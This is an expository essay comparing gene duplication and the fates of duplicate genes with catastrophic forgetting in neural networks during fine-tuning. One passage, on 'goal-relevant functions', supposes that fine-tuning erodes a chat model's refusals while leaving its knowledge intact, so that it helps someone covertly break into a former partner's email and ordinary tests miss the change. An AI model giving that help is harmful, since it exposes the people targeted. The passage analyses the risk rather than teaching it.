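# Gene duplication and catastrophic forgetting: how genes and neural networks gain new functions without losing old ones

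## The terms of the comparison between genes and networks

Gene duplication is a mutation that gives a genome two copies of a gene where it had one. Evolutionary biologists study it as the main source of new genes. Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training an artificial neural network on a new task greatly reduces its performance on earlier tasks. Machine-learning researchers study it as an obstacle to building systems that keep learning after their initial training.

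A gene or a part of a neural network that already has one function must change to gain another. It may lose the old function as it gains the new one, or it may perform both, perhaps neither of them well. But if there are two copies, one can change while the other stays as it was.

### Genes, selection and copies

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a product, usually a protein. Proteins are chains of amino acids, and the order of the bases in the DNA determines the order of the amino acids. Each group of three bases, called a codon, either specifies one amino acid or ends the chain. A mutation is a heritable change in the DNA. The smallest kind replaces a single base, which may leave the amino acid unchanged, replace it with another, or cut the chain short. The geneticist Susumu Ohno put the ratio of these outcomes for random replacements at 6 to 17 to 1 (Ohno (1972), in *An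 Argument for the Genetic Simplicity of Man and other Mammals*), so about seven in ten change one amino acid in the protein and one in 24 truncates it.

Whether an alteration matters depends on its effect on fitness, the expected reproductive success of an organism that carries it compared with others in the population. Most mutations that affect fitness lower it. In purifying selection, natural selection removes mutations that damage a function still in use, because their carriers leave fewer descendants. Biologists can see the effect by comparing the genomes of different species. The protein-coding parts of genes diverge more slowly than non-coding DNA, largely because mutations are missing at the positions where a new base would have changed an amino acid (Hurles, 2004, *Gene Duplication*).

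The strength of this selection varies greatly from one protein to another. Ohno cited other researchers' finding that histone IV, a protein of 110 amino acids by his count, had only two differences between cattle and garden peas. Fibrinopeptides, short pieces that an enzyme cuts off and discards when blood clots, had evolved about 1,500 times faster. He concluded that nearly every position in the histone matters to its function, while the fibrinopeptides have a passive role in which most replacements do no harm.

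Gene duplications are fairly common, and many arise when chromosomes exchange segments during the formation of eggs and sperm. The paired chromosomes normally line up gene for gene, but they can misalign where similar genes sit side by side. *Why Gene Duplication?*, part of Ohno's 1970 book *Evolution by Gene Duplication*, gives an example in which each chromosome carries three copies of a gene, and the third copy on one pairs with the first on the other. After the exchange, one chromosome has five copies and the other has one. Katju and Bergthorsson (2013), in *Copy-number changes in evolution*, report measured rates at three genes in the bacterium *Salmonella*, from about 5 in a million to 2 in a thousand duplications per gene per generation. A given gene is therefore much more likely to be duplicated than a given base within it is to mutate.

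Paralogs are genes in the same genome that descend from a duplicated ancestor. Most vertebrates have at least two genes for lactate dehydrogenase, an enzyme that converts pyruvate to lactate and back. Ohno inferred their common origin from the fact that their products still combine freely into mixed molecules. The version of the enzyme that works well at high pyruvate concentrations predominates in skeletal muscle, which often runs short of oxygen, and the other predominates in the heart after birth. This difference between tissues is an example of gene regulation, the control of when and where cells make a gene's product and how much of it they make.

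Many duplicates disappear from the cell line or mutate into pseudogenes, gene copies that no longer function. An extra copy can also have an effect before any further mutation, because more active copies raise the gene dosage, the amount of gene product. The extra product sometimes helps, but it can also waste resources or upset the balance with other genes. Katju and Bergthorsson cite a measured reduction in fitness of 3 to 16 per cent in *Salmonella*.

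### Weights, loss and training

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the results and passes on a simple transformation of the sum. Neurons are arranged in layers. A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Capacity is how much information, or how many functions, a network of a given size can hold at once.

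Training adjusts the weights so as to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones on some set of data. If w stands for all the weights and L(w) for the loss, one gradient step replaces w with

w − η∇L(w)

where the gradient ∇L(w) gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Mutation has no comparable direction. It arises without regard to whether it will help, and selection then sorts the results across a population, whereas a gradient step starts from a calculation of what would reduce the loss and can alter every weight of a single network at once.

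Pretraining is the first, long stage of this process, on a large and general body of data. A language model in pretraining learns to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained network on new data or a new objective, for instance on conversations that show how an assistant should answer. In its plain form the loss measures only the new task. A developer who wants to protect older behaviour can add a second term:

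L(w) = L_new(w) + λR(w)

Here R(w) grows as the old behaviour deteriorates, and λ sets how much weight that deterioration gets. Such a term is a retention signal. It may be the loss on replayed material, meaning old data or the model's own samples that the developer mixes into the new training. In plain fine-tuning, λ = 0.

### Two research traditions

Geneticists discussed duplication before anyone knew that genes consist of DNA. The first duplicated chromosome segment they characterized was *Bar*, a fruit-fly mutation that narrows the eye, and it led early on to the suggestion that duplicates supply material for later changes of function. In *The Causes of Evolution* (1932), J. B. S. Haldane speculated that a duplicated gene could mutate with less than the usual risk of harm. Hermann Muller, writing about *Bar* in 1936, went further and proposed the rule "every gene from a pre-existing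 gene" (quoted by Demuth and Hahn). This rule has exceptions. *De Novo Genes* (Zhao, Svetec and Begun, 2024) reviews evidence that some genes arise from DNA that was never a gene, though most of the new genes that researchers have identified still seem to come from duplication.

Ohno turned the suggestion into a general theory in *Evolution by Gene Duplication*, which *Evolution at Two Levels* (Carroll, 2005) calls the most influential single publication of its era on the subject. Ohno's argument starts from the conservatism of natural selection, which he likened to a policeman. While a vital function depends on one gene, selection removes mutations that affect the active site, the part of the enzyme that does the chemical work. The enzyme may come to work best at a different acidity or temperature, but Ohno held that the gene can never change its basic character. A redundant copy often escapes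 selection, so it may accumulate "forbidden" mutations until it gains a new function. Two years later Ohno admitted that his book had rather neglected how inefficient this process is, since a redundant copy is more likely to degenerate than to become a new gene.

The study of catastrophic forgetting began in 1989, when Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems with the number one, from 1 + 1 up to 9 + 1 and 1 + 9, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on the 17 corresponding problems with the number two. After a single pass through the new problems, the network no longer answered the old ones properly. Its answers got worse even on 2 + 1 and 1 + 2, which were in both sets.

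McCloskey and Cohen also compared a network with people. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, volunteers had learned one list of paired items and then a second list that gave the same cues new partners. After the same amount of practice on the second list, people kept about half of the first list and the network kept almost none of it. Yet the network learned every pair when the researchers trained it on both lists together, so the failure came from training on one list after the other, not from a lack of capacity. Roger Ratcliff found similar losses in 1990 across networks of several sizes. French (1999) notes in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that researchers generally credit McCloskey and Cohen's paper and Ratcliff's with bringing the problem to the field's attention. The problem persisted in larger models. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*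 (2024) reports that deep networks almost completely lack people's ability to add skills without losing earlier ones.

### The stability-plasticity dilemma

Neural network researchers call this difficulty the stability-plasticity dilemma, a name that goes back to work by Gail Carpenter and Stephen Grossberg in the 1980s. A system needs plasticity to learn new information and stability to keep what it already has. Either is easy to obtain alone. A lookup table is completely stable because it stores every item in its own slot, so a new entry leaves the old ones untouched, but it cannot return an answer for an input it has not stored. A network can generalize to new inputs because many items share the same weights, but this sharing also means that learning one item can alter what the network has learned about others.

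Genes and networks face opposite sides of this dilemma. According to Ohno, a single gene in use is too stable, because purifying selection blocks the changes that a new function would need. Duplication leaves one copy free to change. An ordinary network in fine-tuning is too plastic. It learns the new task readily, and a copy of the old component would preserve the old function. Because copying serves a different purpose in each case, evidence that it works in one does not automatically carry over to the other.

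This is because the two processes test different things. An organism has to survive and reproduce while a new function evolves, so its old functions usually stay under selection. A fish must still digest its food while its lineage evolves a new enzyme. The exceptions are functions that no longer affect fitness and functions that another gene also supplies, as happens after duplication. According to Hurles, the copies may change as long as together they still provide the original function.

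Plain fine-tuning imposes no such condition. Erden and Faltings (2025), in *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI*, write that a network trained on a new task optimizes only the new target, with "no pressure to retain performance on previous tasks". They prefer the term "destructive adaptation" to "forgetting", which suggests that unused knowledge fades. Their essay criticizes current methods and argues for a different design of AI systems, but on this point it only describes the loss function. A network may still keep old abilities that the new task requires. A language model fine-tuned on medical questions in English still needs English grammar to reduce its loss, so getting worse at grammar would be penalized. The same data may contain no French or computer code, in which case the loss would not rise if the model got worse at either.

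### Corresponding parts

The table pairs key terms from the two fields and gives the main difference within each pair. A gate, in the last row, is a mechanism that determines which component or copy acts on a given input.

| In a genome | In a network | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Gene | Component: a neuron, layer or circuit | A gene has a location and a product that biologists can usually identify; a network function often extends over many weights that also serve other functions. |
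| Gene duplication | Copied component, or spare capacity | Duplication happens by chance and often yields a working copy; a network gets a copy only if a developer makes one, and spare capacity has no function at the start. |
| Purifying selection | Retention signal | Selection acts for as long as a function affects fitness; a retention signal exists only if the training objective includes it. |
| Gene regulation | Gate | Regulation evolves together with the genes and acts by cell type, time and amount; a developer designs a gate or trains it, often to choose afresh for each input. |

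Spare capacity and a copied component share a row because both provide room for new learning. A copy starts with the old function and can depart from it in small steps, whereas unused neurons start with no function, and ordinary training doesn't reserve them for the new task.

### Goal-relevant functions

Some of a network's functions give it abilities, while others affect how it uses them. A goal-relevant function is a computation that helps determine which outcomes a network acts to bring about, such as evaluating an action or deciding to refuse. The term applies whether or not the network has wishes or experiences.

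Suppose one user asks a chat assistant how to get back into an email account after losing the password, and another asks how to get into a former partner's account without being noticed. The assistant's language model uses much the same knowledge of passwords and recovery codes in both cases, and the same command of English. If it helps the first user and refuses the second, some computation inside it has distinguished the requests and made the replies differ. That computation is goal-relevant. If fine-tuning changed only that computation, the model would know as much about email accounts as before but would help with the break-in.

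The boundary is blurry, because recognizing the second request as harmful requires a lot of ordinary language understanding. But the example separates two kinds of loss that a single test score can hide. Fine-tuning might damage the model's knowledge of email systems without changing which requests it refuses, or it might remove the refusals and leave the knowledge intact. A test of factual questions would detect only the damaged knowledge.

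## What happens to a duplicated gene

Every gene duplication begins in a single individual. In a population of N animals, each with two sets of chromosomes, the new duplicate sits on one of the 2N copies of its chromosome. Its frequency then rises or falls partly through genetic drift, the random change that occurs because some carriers happen to leave more descendants than others. If the extra copy neither helps nor harms its carriers, the chance that it will eventually spread to every member of the population, or become fixed, is 1/(2N). In a population of 10,000, all but one in 20,000 such duplicates disappear. The chance of fixation is lower if the extra copy reduces fitness and higher if its extra product is useful.

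The spread is also slow. A neutral variant that does become fixed takes about 4N generations on average, or 40,000 generations in a population of 10,000 and 4 million in a population of a million. If a mutation inactivates a given gene about once in a million generations, a duplicate in the larger population will usually stop working before every member carries it.

### Rates of gain and loss

The first estimates from whole genomes came from Lynch and Conery (2000), in *The evolutionary fate and consequences of duplicate genes*. They searched the genomes of six species, including yeast, a fruit fly and a nematode worm, for pairs of similar genes. They dated each pair by the number of silent differences between the two copies, which are changes that leave the protein as it was. Selection mostly doesn't affect silent changes, so their number grows roughly in proportion to the time since the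 duplication. The number of pairs fell steeply with age, whereas every age group would have contained the same number if duplicates arose at a steady rate and lasted forever.

Lynch and Conery used this decline to calculate that duplicates have half-lives of about 3 to 7 million years, depending on the species. They put the average rate of duplication at 0.01 per gene per million years. At that rate, a genome of 15,000 genes would gain about 150 duplicates every million years and lose half of them within the next few million. Lynch and Conery also compared silent changes with changes that alter an amino acid. Young pairs had relatively many amino acid changes, a sign that purifying selection had relaxed after the duplication. Purifying selection was strong again in the few old pairs that survived.

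Researchers later questioned the dating because gene conversion can make an old pair of paralogs look young. In gene conversion, a cell repairs part of one paralog using the similar sequence of the other as a template, which erases differences between them. Osada and Innan (2008), in *Duplication and Gene Conversion in the Drosophila melanogaster Genome*, avoided the problem by comparing species. They counted 31 cases of a single gene becoming a pair since the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* separated from its relative *D. simulans*, about 2.3 million years ago. With about 13,000 single-copy genes in the genome, this gives 0.001 duplications per gene per million years.

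That is a tenth of Lynch and Conery's average across species, but their estimate for the same animal, the fruit fly, was 0.002, only twice as high. Osada and Innan also left out duplications within gene families that already had several members.

Species seem to differ a great deal. *Extent of Gene Duplication in the Genomes of Drosophila, Nematode, and Yeast* (2002) reports only 7 very young-looking pairs in the fly, compared with 58 in yeast and 153 in the nematode, though duplications of whole blocks of genes probably raised the yeast and nematode counts. In yeast, many pairs that look young are actually old. *Variation in gene duplicates with low synonymous divergence in Saccharomyces cerevisiae relative to Caenorhabditis elegans* (2009) traces 47 of the 68 duplications it analyses to an ancient duplication of the entire yeast genome. Counting old pairs as young inflates the estimated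 rate of duplication and probably makes the later decline look too steep, so the true half-lives may be longer than 3 to 7 million years.

### The four fates

The usual fate is loss. While both copies work, a mutation that inactivates one of them does no harm, because the other still supplies the product, and the mutation can spread by drift. If such mutations strike each copy at a rate u per generation, the chance that one copy has stopped working after t generations is about

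1 − e^(−2ut)

Mutations can inactivate either copy, so the chance of losing one is about 2u per generation, where u is the rate of inactivating mutations per copy. If u is one in a million, the chance that one copy has been inactivated reaches one half after roughly 350,000 generations. The organism then has one working gene again, and the inactive copy remains in the genome as a pseudogene until further mutations make it unrecognizable or a deletion removes it.

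A pair can also survive because the organism benefits from the extra gene dosage. Cells need very large amounts of the RNA in their ribosomes, for example, and genomes contain many copies of the genes for it. Selection then removes mutations that would inactivate a copy, but also those that would give it a different function.

In subfunctionalization, the copies divide the ancestor's functions between them. In neofunctionalization, one copy gains a function the ancestor lacked, while the other keeps the old one. These categories can overlap. *Learning Retention Mechanisms and Evolutionary Parameters of Duplicate Genes from Their Expression Data* (DeGiorgio and Assis, 2020) uses the term "specialization" for pairs in which each copy keeps part of the old function and gains a new one.

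In Ohno's theory, later called the classical model, only a rare useful mutation can save a redundant copy from loss, so most pairs should disappear within a few million generations. But Force, Lynch and colleagues (1999), in *Preservation of Duplicate Genes by Complementary, Degenerative Mutations*, pointed to species that had kept far more pairs than this theory predicts after their ancestors duplicated their whole genome. In several groups of fish, 30 to 75 per cent of the duplicates were still working after 50 to 100 million years. About half were still working in the frog *Xenopus laevis* after 30 million years, and 72 per cent in maize after 11 million.

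Dosage balance might explain some of this. A whole-genome duplication doubles every gene at once, which preserves the balance between genes whose products work together. Losing a single copy would upset that balance. Force and colleagues doubted that this was the main reason, at least for the enzymes in these surveys, since most of the genes had lost a copy in some related species without apparent serious harm. They also knew of no convincing evidence that most of the surviving copies had gained new functions. According to DeGiorgio and Assis, dosage balance can keep both copies working for a while, during which other mutations may make both worth keeping in the long term.

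### The duplication-degeneration-complementation model

Force and colleagues proposed that harmful mutations can preserve a pair of duplicated genes. Many genes have several regulatory elements, stretches of DNA that switch the gene on in a particular tissue or at a particular stage of life. The fruit-fly gene *cut* has such elements spread over about 120,000 bases, and the mutations that damage them fall into five groups that affect different tissues. A mutation can therefore remove one part of a gene's activity and leave the rest intact.

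A fish gene might have two elements, one that switches it on in the fin and one that switches it on in the brain, and the fish needs the protein in both places. After duplication, each copy has both elements. If a mutation then destroys the fin element of copy 1, the fish is unharmed because copy 2 still makes the protein in the fin, and the mutation may become fixed by drift.

From then on, only copy 2 makes the protein in the fin, so purifying selection removes any mutation that disables its fin element or its protein-coding part. Both copies still have a working brain element, but the fish needs only one. If a mutation disables copy 1's brain element, which is its last working element, or its protein-coding part, copy 1 becomes a pseudogene. If copy 2 loses its brain element instead, the fish needs copy 1 for the brain and copy 2 for the fin, so purifying selection preserves both.

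Both mutations only do damage, and selection favours neither. The two copies together do exactly what the single gene did before, so the process adds no function. Force and colleagues named it duplication-degeneration-complementation because, after the degeneration, each copy makes up for what the other has lost.

The chance of this outcome depends on how often mutations hit the elements. Let r be the rate at which they destroy any one regulatory element, and c the rate at which they destroy the protein-coding part. The first mutation leaves the affected copy alive if it hits one of its two elements, which has a probability of 2r/(c + 2r). Three kinds of harmful mutation can then still become fixed: one in the coding part of copy 1, at rate c, and one in the remaining brain element of either copy, at rate r each. Only the loss of copy 2's brain element preserves the pair. The overall probability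 is

P = 2r/(c + 2r) × r/(c + 2r)

If all the rates are equal, P is 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, or about 22 per cent. The same reasoning extends to genes with more elements, as the table shows for three.

| Rate for each element, compared with the coding part | Both copies preserved, two elements | Both copies preserved, three elements |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| Equal | 22% | 40% |
| Ten times | 45% | 70% |

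The process can also be gradual, with mutations weakening both copies instead of removing whole elements. Once the two together make just enough protein, selection opposes any further reduction in either copy's output.

The calculation assumes that one working gene is enough, that every element is essential and that drift decides which mutations become fixed. The last condition requires a fairly small population. Force and colleagues set the limit where population size times mutation rate equals 0.01, or 10,000 individuals if the mutation rate is one in a million. The model therefore suits many vertebrates better than flies or microbes. *Evolution of a New Function by Degenerative Mutation in Cephalochordate Steroid Receptors* (2008) notes that all the major models up to then also assumed that the products of the two copies do not affect each other. This assumption fails for proteins such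 as lactate dehydrogenase, whose two versions combine into mixed molecules, so a defective version could interfere with the working one.

Real pairs often look like the result of this process. In the mouse embryo, the paralogs *Hoxa1* and *Hoxb1* help determine the identity of neighbouring hindbrain segments. They differ partly in an element that lets *Hoxb1* sustain its own activity. *The limits of subfunctionalization* (2007) describes how Tvrdik and Capecchi inserted this element into the control region of *Hoxa1* to reconstruct what the undivided ancestor may have been like. In *Comparative genomics using Fugu reveals insights into regulatory subfunctionalization*, Woolfe and Elgar (2007) compared more than 800 conserved non-coding stretches of DNA around genes duplicated in fish. The two copies had kept and lost different stretches, in a pattern that suggests they divided the original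 functions.

### Ohno's dilemma

Subfunctionalization explains why two copies remain, but not where new functions come from. In Ohno's account, a redundant copy must gain a useful mutation before a harmful one inactivates it. Sidow, quoted by Force and colleagues, described this in 1996 as a "race between entropic decay and chance acquisition of an advantageous regulatory mutation". Biologists now call the problem Ohno's dilemma, because the lack of selection that lets a copy change also lets harmful mutations persist in it.

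Suppose that useful mutations strike the copy at rate b and inactivating ones at rate d, and that selection ignores the copy until one or the other occurs. The probability that the useful mutation comes first is

b/(b + d)

If inactivating mutations are 1,000 times as frequent as useful ones, the chance that a useful one comes first is 1/1,001, or about 0.1 per cent. A higher mutation rate doesn't improve this chance, because it makes both kinds more frequent by the same factor. The figure of 1,000 is only an illustration, and the true ratio must vary with the gene and the function. The real chance may be lower than the formula gives, since a useful mutation starts in one individual and can disappear by chance before selection spreads it.

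At Osada and Innan's rate, a fly lineage with 13,000 single-copy genes gains about 13 duplicates per million years. If one in a thousand of these duplicates acquired a new function, a new function would arise this way about once in 77 million years.

The second copy is more likely to gain a new function if selection acts on it in the meantime. Extra dosage or earlier subfunctionalization can keep it under selection. The copy may also be duplicated again, providing more copies in which useful mutations can occur. Or the ancestral gene may already have had the new activity in a weak form, which selection can improve from the start. All of these differ from Ohno's account, in which the copy does nothing for the organism until it acquires its new function.

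### A laboratory test with a fluorescent protein

Sequenced genomes contain few traces of failed duplicates, so they are a poor source for studying how duplicates succeed or fail. In *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis*, Mihajlovic, Iyengar and colleagues (2025) studied this process in the laboratory, using the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and a gene for a fluorescent protein from a marine relative of corals. The protein glows both blue and green under violet light. The team started from a variant about equally bright in both colours.

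Earlier experiments on duplicated genes had not controlled the number of copies. Neighbouring copies of a gene recombine easily, so bacteria often gain further copies or lose the second one, and any advantage may then come from dosage alone. Mihajlovic and colleagues prevented this by placing two copies in opposite directions on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA separate from the chromosome. Each copy had its own chemical switch, so the researchers could turn on either one to see whether it still worked. The control plasmid was the same size and also carried two copies, but three amino-acid changes had made one of them non-fluorescent from the start.

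Each round of the experiment began with mutagenesis, which altered about two amino acids per gene. A sorting machine then measured the light from individual cells and kept the brightest 60 per cent in the first round, 1 per cent in the second and 0.01 per cent in each of the last three. The researchers selected for green, for blue, for both colours together, for green and against blue, for blue and against green, or for neither. These six regimes, with two kinds of plasmid and three repeats, made 36 evolution experiments of five rounds each.

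The experiment supported the first part of Ohno's argument. Under selection for green, the first round of mutagenesis abolished fluorescence in 73.7 per cent of the single-copy variants but only 59 per cent of the double-copy ones. The double-copy figure is close to the roughly 55 per cent expected if each copy fails independently about 74 per cent of the time (0.74 × 0.74). In the second round, 36 per cent of the double-copy cells still glowed, compared with 18.4 per cent of the single-copy cells. Genes in the double-copy populations also accumulated more mutations, with an average of 0.83 amino-acid changes each after one round, compared with 0.46 in the single-copy populations.

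The protection didn't last. The team tested about 300 double-copy variants from each round and found that one of the two copies was already inactive in 38 per cent of cells after the first round, and in 81 per cent by the end of the fourth. From the third round on, the populations no longer differed in robustness. Both kinds then became more robust, probably because they had acquired mutations that stabilize the protein.

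Having two copies also didn't make the new phenotype evolve faster. The double-copy cells were brighter in green throughout, but they had started out about 1.5 times as bright as the single-copy cells. Relative to their own ancestors, the single-copy populations had improved more in rounds one, two and five, and the other two rounds showed no significant difference. However, a combination of two beneficial mutations passed a frequency of 1 per cent in the double-copy populations in round three, one round earlier than in the single-copy populations.

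Mihajlovic and colleagues offer two explanations, which may both be true. One is that the shift towards green needed only single amino-acid changes, which appeared in the first round in both kinds of population because there were more than 10,000 cells and a high mutation rate. A second copy might help more where a new function needs several mutations together. The other explanation is Ohno's dilemma. So many second copies became inactive so early that the redundancy could help only if a useful mutation arose almost at once.

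The selection for green is also a limited test of Ohno's idea, because losing blue carried no penalty, so a single gene could turn green without giving up anything the cell needed. Selecting for green and blue together comes closer to the problem of adding a function while keeping an old one. Since mutations that improve green reduce blue, the researchers expected each copy to specialize in a different colour. They found no such specialization, even in cells where both copies still worked, and the two mutations that shift the protein's light towards green stayed below 1 per cent. They could not explain this result and suggest trying other selection strategies.

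Their conditions were also far from natural. The mutation rate was very high, selection was intense, and each cell held about ten plasmids. At two amino-acid changes per gene per round, a useful mutation would often have arrived with a destructive one, which is rare in nature. The single-copy and double-copy populations never competed, although in the wild the brighter double-copy cells would have had an immediate advantage from dosage. Tomanek (2024), in *Shining a light on Ohno's dilemma*, adds that preventing recombination ruled out temporary increases in copy number, which might have kept working copies in the population. The experiment is good evidence that redundancy by itself protects a gene only briefly, but weaker evidence about how often duplication leads to new functions in nature. Mihajlovic and colleagues call for tests with other genes and other kinds of selection.

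### How common each fate is

Biologists have to infer the fate of natural duplicates from what survives. Loss is clearly the most common outcome for duplicates of single genes. Biologists are much less certain how the survivors divide among the other fates, because large surveys cannot test each gene's function and rely on proxies instead.

DeGiorgio and Assis used gene expression, the level of a gene's activity in different tissues. They trained a neural network on simulated duplicates and then applied it to real ones from *Drosophila*. For each pair, it compared the older copy, the newer copy and the single gene of a related species across six tissues. It classified 61 per cent of the pairs as neofunctionalized in the newer copy and only a handful as subfunctionalized. (The paper gives the number of pairs as 208, but its percentages and counts fit 280.)

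This result looks like strong support for Ohno, and it would be surprising if useful mutations won only one race in a thousand. But it depends heavily on the method. An earlier classifier gave the same answer as the new one for only 59 per cent of the pairs. In simulations, where the right answer was known, the new classifier was correct 80 per cent of the time and the old one 69 per cent.

The definition of neofunctionalization is also a problem. Both methods compare expression levels, and the new one classifies a pair as neofunctionalized if one copy's expression has moved away from the ancestral level while the other's has stayed there. A copy that has only become less active can therefore qualify. The newer copies in this class did tend towards lower expression, which DeGiorgio and Assis connect with the large number that are active mainly in the testis. A gene that is active in fewer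 tissues than its ancestor may have a new role in them, but expression data alone cannot establish that it does.

Some copies also differ from the original gene from the start. Cells occasionally turn a gene's RNA transcript back into DNA and insert it elsewhere in the genome. The resulting copy has the protein-coding sequence but lacks the old regulatory elements, so it may be regulated differently right away. Ohno's dilemma hardly applies to such a copy, because it doesn't need a rare mutation to make it different.

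Other researchers have compared how fast the two copies change. If one keeps the old function while the other acquires a new one, the second should evolve faster. *Unveiling the functional fate of duplicated genes through expression profiling and structural analysis* (2025) examines 926,814 duplications in the gene families of 143 species. The two proteins had evolved at similar rates in 86 per cent of duplications and at clearly different rates in 14 per cent. In the unequal pairs, the slower copy tended to stay closer to related unduplicated genes in predicted structure and expression, which is consistent with Ohno's model. In *Asymmetric Sequence Divergence of Duplicate Genes*, Conant and Wagner (2003) had found unequal rates in 20 to 30 per cent of pairs in four genomes.

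These percentages don't directly show how many pairs met each fate. About 70 per cent of the duplications in the 2025 survey were on the outermost branches of the family trees, so many of the pairs may have been too young to have diverged. *Long-Term Asymmetrical Acceleration of Protein Evolution after Gene Duplication* (Pich i Roselló and Kondrashov, 2014) found that in mammals both copies speed up by a similar amount at first, and that the copy in the original position usually returns to its old rate soon afterwards. Two copies can also evolve at equal rates while dividing regulatory elements between them, because that division doesn't change the proteins. A faster rate doesn't always mean a new function, since a copy that is decaying under relaxed selection also changes quickly. Conant and Wagner attributed most of the inequality they saw to relaxed selection.

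The fish data thus favour subfunctionalization and the fly data neofunctionalization, and part of this disagreement may reflect a real difference between the animals. Drift is stronger in small populations, where Force and colleagues' model works best, while selection can act on smaller advantages in the very large populations of flies. But the two kinds of study also measure different things, and neither can easily show whether a function that looks new in one copy was already present in a weaker form before the gene was duplicated.

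## Escape from adaptive conflict

A function that looks new in one copy of a gene may have existed before the gene was duplicated, because many proteins do more than one thing. An enzyme may act strongly on its usual substrate, the molecule it converts, and weakly on several similar molecules. If a weak activity becomes useful, natural selection favors mutations that strengthen it, but some of them will damage the original function.

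Adaptive conflict occurs when one gene has two functions and improving either worsens the other. Storz (2009), in *Gene Duplication and the Resolution of Adaptive Conflict*, gives the example of an enzyme that acts on substrates A and B. A mutation that raises its activity on A may fail to spread because it reduces its activity on B too much, and vice versa, so the enzyme stays mediocre at both. After a duplication, one copy can improve on A while the other improves on B, which biologists call escape from adaptive conflict.

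Storz traces the idea to a 1991 paper by Joram Piatigorsky and Graeme Wistow and a 1994 paper by Austin Hughes. Piatigorsky and Wistow wrote about crystallins, structural proteins in the lens of the eye. Crystallins make up 60 per cent of the protein in vertebrate lenses, according to Voordeckers, Brown and colleagues (2012), in *Reconstruction of Ancestral Metabolic Enzymes Reveals Molecular Mechanisms Underlying Evolutionary Innovation*. Many have paralogs that work as enzymes or as chaperones, which help other proteins fold. Piatigorsky and Wistow argued that such proteins took on their role in the lens before their genes duplicated.

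### Three predictions

The model predicts that the single ancestor of two paralogs had both functions, that selection could not optimize it for both at once, and that after the duplication useful mutations improved a different function in each copy.

The table compares the model with neofunctionalization and with neutral subfunctionalization, the process that Force and colleagues described.

| Model | Functions of the ancestor | Changes after duplication | Effect on the old functions |
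|---|---|---|---|
| Neofunctionalization | The old one only | Useful mutations in one copy | None |
| Neutral subfunctionalization | Both | Harmful mutations in both copies, fixed by drift | Divided, but no better than before |
| Escape from adaptive conflict | Both, in conflict | Useful mutations in both copies | Divided and improved |

In *Molecular Evolution of Anthocyanin Biosynthesis in Morning Glories*, Des Marais (2008) distinguishes escape from adaptive conflict and neofunctionalization by testing whether both copies underwent adaptive change and whether the ancestral function improved. He suspects that many published cases of neofunctionalization are escapes from conflict, because the researchers never established what the gene did before it duplicated or whether the supposedly unchanged copy had also improved.

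The model also makes Ohno's dilemma less severe. Under adaptive conflict, both functions already matter to the organism, so a mutation in either copy that improves either function can be beneficial immediately. Des Marais therefore expects duplicates of such genes to survive more often, but notes that no one knows what fraction of genes gain a second function before they duplicate. Until such a mutation arises, one copy could still be inactivated, because the other can still perform both functions.

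### Specialization and dosage

A pair of genes can outperform its single ancestor through gene dosage alone. A numerical example separates this effect from the benefit of specialization. Suppose a gene supplies two activities, in amounts a and b, and the organism needs both equally. A fully specialized gene supplies 1 unit of one activity and none of the other. How much a generalist supplies depends on the trade-off, meaning how much of one activity a gene must give up to gain more of the other.

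Let the trade-off be

√a + √b = 1

A gene that supplies both activities equally then has √a = √b = 1/2, so it gives only 0.25 of each. This is a strong trade-off, because the generalist gives only a quarter of what a specialist gives in either activity. Two generalists together give 0.5 of each, a gain due entirely to dosage. Two specialists, one for each activity, give 1 of each, and the extra 0.5 comes from specialization.

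Under a linear trade-off, a + b = 1, a generalist gives 0.5 of each activity, so two generalists supply 1 of each, the same as two specialists. Under a weak trade-off, a² + b² = 1, a generalist gives 0.71 of each activity, so two generalists supply 1.41 of each, more than two specialists can.

| Trade-off | One generalist | Two generalists | Two specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong: √a + √b = 1 | 0.25 of each | 0.5 of each | 1 of each |
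| Linear: a + b = 1 | 0.5 of each | 1 of each | 1 of each |
| Weak: a² + b² = 1 | 0.71 of each | 1.41 of each | 1 of each |

These trade-offs all have the form a^p + b^p = 1, with p equal to 1/2, 1 and 2. Two specialists supply 1 of each activity, and two generalists supply 2^(1 − 1/p), which is less than 1 only if p is less than 1. A second copy therefore favours specialization only when the trade-off is strong. Keeping total protein constant doesn't change this result, since it halves the output of both pairs.

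The example also gives a rough standard for judging real cases. For specialization to be worthwhile, a specialist must be more than twice as good at its one activity as a generalist, because a second generalist would have doubled the activity anyway. Finding an improved function in each copy is not enough to show this, since the specialist in every row of the table is better at its one activity than a generalist.

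Specialization may not begin even when the trade-off is strong. Suppose that one of two generalist copies shifts from 0.25 of each activity to 0.36 of a and 0.16 of b, which still satisfies the square-root rule. The pair now supplies 0.61 of a and 0.41 of b. The sum has risen from 1 to 1.02, but an organism limited by its scarcer activity is worse off until the other copy shifts in the opposite direction, which brings both activities to 0.52. Either a weak trade-off or a harmful first step might explain why the two copies of the fluorescent protein gene in Mihajlovic and colleagues' experiment did not specialize when the cells had to glow both blue and green.

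### GAL1 and GAL3 in yeast

Baker's yeast, *Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, can live on the sugar galactose but prefers glucose, so it makes the enzymes for digesting galactose only when it needs them. The gene *GAL1* encodes the first of these enzymes, galactokinase, which attaches a phosphate group to the sugar. An activator protein, Gal4, can switch *GAL1* on, but a repressor, Gal80, normally blocks Gal4. When galactose enters the cell, a sensor protein, Gal3, binds Gal80, which frees Gal4 to switch on *GAL1*.

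*GAL1* and *GAL3* are paralogs from a duplication of the whole yeast genome about 100 million years ago, and they are still 74 per cent identical. The related yeast *Kluyveromyces lactis*, whose lineage separated before that duplication, has a single gene whose protein acts as both sensor and enzyme. Gal3 in baker's yeast no longer works as a galactokinase, partly because its active site has lost two amino acids. Restoring them brings back a little of the enzyme activity.

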